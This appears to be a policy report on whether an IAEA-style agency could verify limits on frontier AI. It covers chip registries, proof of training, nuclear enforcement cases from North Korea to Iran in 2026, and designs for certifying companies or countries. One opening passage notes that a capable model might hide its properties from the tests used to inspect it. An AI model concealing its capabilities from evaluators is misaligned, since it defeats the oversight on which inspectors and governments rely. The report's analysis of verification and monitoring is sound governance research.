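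This argument is strong, but it proves slightly less than it seems to. Checking an answer is often easier than producing it. For example, a tester can see that an attack worked without being able to devise it. Inspectors could also use their own AI systems, if they had ones they trusted. The IAEA cannot prove a negative either, even when it draws its broader conclusion about a state. The important difference is that a capable model might hide its properties from the tests used to inspect it, which nuclear material cannot do.

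Even a good threshold on training would not cover what happens afterwards. Developers can make a trained model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each problem. They can also fine-tune it, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to Ansari. Recursive self-improvement makes the problem worse. Most proposals would permit a data centre that only ran an approved model, but that model could be used to develop better training methods, which would reduce the number of chips everyone else needed.

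Software can sometimes distinguish AI training from other computing without seeing the data. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested them against operators who try to fool them. Detecting training also doesn't help if the forbidden activity is AI research by a running model, because such a model could look much like one doing ordinary tasks for customers.

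*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests limiting how companies divide up their compute. One option is to require that at least 70% goes to running models for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that others can see, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the split. They wouldn't have to measure how dangerous a model is, but they would still have to decide whether a project was really safety research.

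AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) goes further by proposing to place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They would look at the largest computing jobs, ask what each was for and limit how long AI agents could work unsupervised. Inspectors could probably catch a company automating its research at a site they knew about, but they would have to judge intentions, which the Acheson–Lilienthal report's plan was meant to avoid.

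Inspectors still cannot check hidden sites, and this is where the nuclear comparison is weakest. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out algorithmic progress in a secret data centre. Inspectors could plausibly verify that a known site had done no large training run, but they couldn't yet certify that a model was harmless.

### Inspecting without exposing secrets

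The IAEA can measure what enters and leaves a secret process without watching the process itself. An AI inspectorate would want the same arrangement, because a company's code, training data and model weights are worth stealing, and a foreign inspector who can read them can pass them on. Engineers have proposed many tools for this. Ansari rates 20 by how close they are to use, from his own reading of the published research. These are the ones that matter most for an inspectorate:

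| Tool | What inspectors would learn | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Whether a site is running a very large load | Usable now for rough detection |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | Near-term |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term with software; secure hardware needs research |
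| Meter built into the chip | How much computing it has done | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Whether a declared run really produced the model | Needs research |
| Joint control of training | Nothing new, but no run could start without several governments' approval | Speculative |

A chip registry is the closest equivalent to nuclear material accountancy. Each chip gets an identity number, and every sale or transfer goes into a common record. Belfield thinks a first version could work with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors would then visit data centres and compare randomly chosen racks with the record. These visits need no new technology and need not reveal what the chips are computing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and remote video inspection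 as relatively established and intrusive mainly during set-up.

Between visits, a server could send a chip a coded question and time the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers quickly must be nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The check shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is being used for.

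Inspectors would like chips to report how much computing they have done. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but they exist for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's basic software may be able to tamper with them. A secure meter would take between 18 months and four years to develop, according to an estimate Ansari cites, and another four years to become widespread enough. By then the threshold may have fallen considerably.

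Proof of training would let inspectors check a developer's account of a training run. During the run, the developer regularly saves the model's weights and records the data it uses between saves. It gives inspectors a short digital fingerprint of each saved copy, which reveals nothing about the weights but would no longer match if anyone altered them. Inspectors later choose a stretch of the run, repeat it and check whether they arrive at the next saved copy. Repeating it requires access to the real weights and data, so one proposal is to use a computer cluster that both sides trust. The methods are not yet provably secure, and inspectors cannot use them to detect a run that the developer never declared.

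It is difficult to build a machine that both rivals trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring all the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on such a machine. Ansari argues that hardware does not have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence, as it does with an IAEA seal. A government laboratory could alter a few chips by hand, but not thousands. He worries more about a state that builds a weakness into a whole production run.

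On-site inspection is the only tool on the list that is both ready and well suited to a treaty. An obvious alternative to waiting is therefore the AI Frontiers proposal to place inspectors inside AI companies, with read-only access to code, work logs and internal messages. The article accepts that this would expose trade secrets, but argues that foreign intelligence services can steal them anyway. Even if that is true, a government that expects some theft can still refuse to hand over everything. The article also cites the precedent of American and Russian inspectors counting each other's nuclear warheads, but this is weaker than it looks because they could count warheads without reading the designs.

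Barnett describes a last resort that protects secrets completely, in which the owners switch the chips off and foreign inspectors confirm that they have no power. This also stops all useful work. While the chips are running, inspectors can already count them and monitor their power use without learning much about the models, but they can't yet verify what the chips are doing without learning more. Military data centres would be harder still to inspect, since a state may refuse to let anyone count the chips there.

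### What researchers accept and reject

Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They generally accept that both technologies have civilian and military uses and could do enormous harm. Several also borrow the idea of controlling a scarce physical input, with chips in place of uranium and plutonium. Most of those that discuss an IAEA for AI stress its limits, and many reject copying any single institution. Their reasons include the speed of AI progress, the leading role of private companies and the difficulty of monitoring software.

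Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because it shows what would not work. Nuclear history also offers concepts for understanding rivalry between states, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered international ownership of nuclear plants. This is a reasonable case for studying that history, but it gives little support for copying the IAEA.

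The review's main counterpoint on inspection is a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker. He argued that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as nuclear arms control if governments focused on chips and developed the methods in advance. Three years later, Ansari found no working prototype of a secure chip meter.

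## Whether states would join and obey an AI agency

IAEA inspectors work mostly in countries without nuclear weapons, since the five recognised nuclear powers decide for themselves which civilian sites to open. An AI agency on the same terms would largely exempt the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all frontier models. The fourth premise, that states would accept inspection in return for something they want, therefore has to hold for those two countries.

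### What an agency could offer

The NPT was unequal from the start. Most of the states that signed it had no realistic path to a bomb, and they gave up only the option of building one in exchange for reactors, fuel and some confidence that their neighbours had given it up too. The treaty commits its five nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament, but more than half a century after it took effect, all five still have their weapons. Other members regularly complain about this, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

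West Germany and Japan had a more practical objection, that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage against American competitors. President Johnson responded in 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the IAEA as well. He could do so because the weapons plants stayed closed to inspectors. A similar offer on AI would be harder to make, since American companies develop their commercial models and their most dangerous ones in the same data centres.

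A common reply is that US–Soviet arms control is a better precedent for the two leaders than the NPT. In May 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit their missile defences and freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory, so each side monitored the other from outside. Belfield lists the methods as satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. The superpowers did not let inspectors in until their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

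This shows that rivals can limit themselves without trusting each other, but it is less encouraging about inspection. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot see what the chips in a data centre are doing. The two arsenals were also roughly equal by 1972, whereas a cap on AI today would freeze an American lead. That gives China much the same reason to refuse that the Soviet Union had in 1946. The United States may not want a cap either. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the country was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

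An agency could probably help the two leading countries most by giving each of them information about the other. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues that governments already agree on quite a lot. He writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that people generally don't want AI to go rogue or to make biological weapons easy to create. If inspectors could confirm that everyone with a great deal of computing power was taking the basic precautions, no country would have to abandon caution to keep up.

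Other countries might join to buy chips. Belfield wants to back his agency with a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would refuse to export large quantities of advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. Sellers could keep imposing conditions because a state near the frontier has to keep buying new chips. This gives them more lasting leverage than selling a reactor, which runs for decades whatever its owner does next.

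The United States doesn't need the chips, though, and China needs them less as its own manufacturers improve. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely, because of hostility between the United States and China, Chinese objections to existing export controls, and Western fear of espionage. He concedes that it would invite the same complaint of unfairness as the NPT, and that large chip importers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. Such an agency could stop allies from undercutting each other's safety rules, but it would do little about the race with China.

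### What happened when states broke nuclear rules

The fifth premise is that violations have consequences. Once the IAEA has reported a state, these depend on what the Security Council's members want.

North Korea is the worst case. Its safeguards agreement came into force in 1992, and it declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the IAEA's samples pointed to several times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the Board reported it to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme in 1994, with IAEA inspectors watching. The deal collapsed in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and it tested its first bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned for a time but had to leave again in 2009. The agency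 has since followed the programme remotely (UN News, 2025).

The Council did nothing about Syria. Israel bombed a building in the country's eastern desert in 2007, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been an undeclared nuclear reactor. The Board reported Syria to the Council that June, but Russia and China opposed any action. The case began to progress only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), a British statement to the Board, credits the new government with significant steps towards resolving questions that had been open for fifteen years.

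### Iran since June 2025

Iran was inspected more than either of them. After the IAEA reported Iran's secret nuclear work to the Security Council in 2006, sanctions helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited enrichment and gave inspectors extensive access. The United States withdrew in 2018. Iran then expanded its enrichment, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), concerns three undeclared sites from a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s, and Iran's failure to explain uranium traces that inspectors had found. It does not conclude that Iran was building a bomb. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it and 11 states abstained, according to the German broadcaster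 DW. Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site. The Board put off formally reporting Iran to the Security Council.

Israel started bombing Iran on the day inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law.

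The inspectors lost track of a lot of uranium. The IAEA estimates in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched up to 60% when the bombing began. At 60%, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

Negotiators twice seemed close to getting the inspectors back in. Grossi signed an agreement on procedures with Iran's foreign minister in Cairo in September 2025, but Iran cancelled it in November, on the day the Board passed another resolution. In February 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored its most enriched uranium, and the agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran had just told the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable"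 under threat of attack. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

In June the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Grossi indicated that his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran insisted that the visits would happen only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026).

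The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding. It was the first such report in twenty years (ABC News, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*, 2026). The vote was reportedly 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). In a joint statement, the four Western sponsors said the Board had waited because it wanted to give Iran more chances to comply (Farrey, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

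Iran's foreign ministry replied that any non-compliance was a result of the attacks. The original finding came a day before the first bombs, so the attacks cannot explain it, but they do reasonably explain how the agency lost access. Other governments will have noticed that Iran was bombed despite being under inspection, while North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, was not.

Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi asked for immediate access again at a Security Council meeting in October. By 19 November, the only inspections in the last quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Seventeen months after the first strikes, the agency still did not know where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

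### Whether detection is worth having without enforcement

Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, likes the idea of an IAEA for AI and thinks chips are easier to track than nuclear material. But the IAEA had access in Iran and almost nobody doubted its main conclusions, and war still broke out. He concludes that an AI agency may be necessary but would not be enough, because it could not tell governments what to do about a state that refuses to comply.

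Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. An AI inspector might know of every large data centre and still miss a company disabling a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year from a bomb, which left time to negotiate. Brundage thinks the equivalent time in AI could be hours or even minutes for some changes, though he admits that nobody knows.

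Before the war, the policy researcher Akash Wasil reached a similar view in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024). The paper adds two cases from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which can send inspectors at twelve hours' notice. The organisation suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but Russia's support protected Syria from stricter measures in the Security Council. When the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, no official investigation followed. Wasil infers that enforcement depends on the great powers and that compliance will vary with politics.

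This is a serious problem for AI because the United States and China, the states most likely to break an AI agreement in a way that matters, can both veto Security Council action. Even without a veto, a process as slow as Iran's, which took fifteen months, would be nearly useless. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability falls by almost three-quarters, even at the lowest estimate of algorithmic progress.

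Governments once found a way around the Security Council veto. Under the resolution that endorsed the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, a party could complain that Iran was in breach, and the old sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. This meant that no permanent member could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later, but it did not get the inspectors back in. Russia and China had agreed to the mechanism for Iran, and it's hard to see either accepting it for itself.

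Detection still has some value without enforcement. Wasil points out that the agency's findings in the 2000s led to the sanctions and negotiations that produced the 2015 deal, and Brundage thinks that deal might have prevented the war if it had survived. In North Korea, the plutonium discrepancy gave other governments more than a decade's warning and led to an eight-year freeze. Wasil similarly argues that an AI agreement would need to hold only until researchers learn how to control advanced systems.

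Inspectors can also reassure states that nobody is cheating, which is their job most of the time. This may be their main use between the United States and China. If each could see that the other was keeping to a limit, it would have less reason to break the limit first. And if one cheated, the other could stop complying without the Security Council's permission. The threat that the other side would stop complying also enforced US–Soviet arms control.

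### Inspecting companies or certifying countries

Belfield's agency would work much as the IAEA does, setting standards, monitoring AI companies and data centres, and eventually sending its own auditors to the largest sites. The penalty for non-compliance would be losing access to advanced chips, and imposing it would not require a Security Council vote. The firms that control chip production are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a handful of governments could run the scheme.

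*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that certifies countries instead of companies. National regulators would license and inspect AI developers, and the international body would check whether each country had adequate rules and enforced them. Members would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries.

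| | Belfield | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the international body checks | Companies and data centres | Countries' laws and regulators |
| Who deals with the companies | The agency, alongside national regulators | National regulators, unless a state asks for help |
| Penalty | No advanced chips | No access to members' markets, and possibly no chips |
| Precedents | IAEA and NPT | Aviation, shipping and financial crime bodies |

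The precedent in aviation is the International Civil Aviation Organization, which writes safety standards but cannot ground an aircraft. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet the standards and can ban their airlines from the United States if they don't. The Financial Action Task Force publishes lists of countries with weak controls against money laundering.

Trager and colleagues would go further and make the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Normally some government has to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would prefer that another did it. Under this proposal, every member would already have the penalty in its own law, so avoiding its use would take political effort. The proposal cites a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that treaties with trade or finance provisions were the most likely to achieve their aims.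 But if one or two large markets left, others might follow.

Certification also reduces the risk that inspections will expose secrets. Trager and colleagues worry that less advanced states would use an inspectorate to learn about frontier technology, which they say is believed to have happened at the IAEA. If American officials inspect American companies, no foreign inspector has to see the code. But China and the United States would then have to trust each other's regulators, where each would most want an independent check. The scheme also excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, so a government could avoid the rules by moving its most dangerous project there.

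Trade penalties work best against small countries. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but did not blacklist it. An import ban would be even harder to apply to the United States or China, because it might cover nearly everything either country exports once companies use AI for most of their work. The certification scheme is probably the better design for the other 190 or so countries, but neither design has a penalty for the United States or China that is both severe and credible.

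### The time available

The sixth premise is that governments could build the agency in time. The March 2028 date in OpenAI's forecast of automated research is less than five years after its leaders proposed an IAEA for AI. The nuclear system took much longer. If AI governance moved at the same speed, counting from OpenAI's essay of May 2023 as if it were Eisenhower's speech of December 1953, it would reach the same stages in these years:

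| Nuclear milestone | Time after Eisenhower's speech | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1957: IAEA founded | 3 years 8 months | 2027 |
| 1970: NPT in force | 16 years | 2039 |
| 1972: first US–Soviet limits on long-range missiles | 18 years | 2041 |
| 1997: Model Additional Protocol | 43 years | 2066 |

On this schedule, the agency would exist by March 2028 but could inspect only what states had volunteered. Belfield finds the slow start somewhat reassuring because the IAEA's first safeguards covered only small reactors and expanded later. He expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build. This is a reasonable way to build an agency, but it assumes that AI will advance slowly enough for the agency to keep up.

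Governments could move faster on AI than they did on nuclear controls, since most of the nuclear delay was political. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments used the IAEA to negotiate a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which came into force that October. The Financial Action Task Force published its first recommendations within a year of its creation in 1989. Trager and colleagues suggest that governments could agree on the structure of an AI certification body within six months of a summit.

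Inspection powers have been slower to arrive, even after a shock. The Additional Protocol came six years after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. OpenAI's forecast may be too early, and controls on compute would still be useful after AI had begun to automate research. But inspectors could have real access by 2028 only if the United States and China wanted it very soon.

### Where governments stand

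The UN has so far created a panel of AI experts rather than an inspection agency. In September 2024, an advisory body appointed by Secretary-General António Guterres considered an international AI agency and decided not to recommend one yet, but left open the possibility of an institution with verification and enforcement powers if the risks became more serious. It did recommend a scientific panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts assess the evidence on AI and have no authority over governments or companies. The United States objected even to this panel when the Assembly approved its members in February 2026.

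China is keener on a new institution. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised coordinating rules and sharing AI with developing countries. This resembles the IAEA's role in promoting peaceful nuclear technology, and it would appeal to states that are short of chips because of American export controls.

Trump told the UN on 22 September 2026 that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. The next day Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the Security Council for global cooperation. Amodei said that managing the risks was too big a task for any one company. Both men promised to slow down if they saw a threat, although ABC News noted that their companies had released new models in the week since the two first called for controlling the pace of frontier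 AI development.

Besides common standards, Altman asked for fast and accurate incident reports and secure channels for governments and companies to share them. These measures are much closer to the Chernobyl convention than to a safeguards agreement, and the United States and China could agree to all of them without opening any data centres to inspectors.
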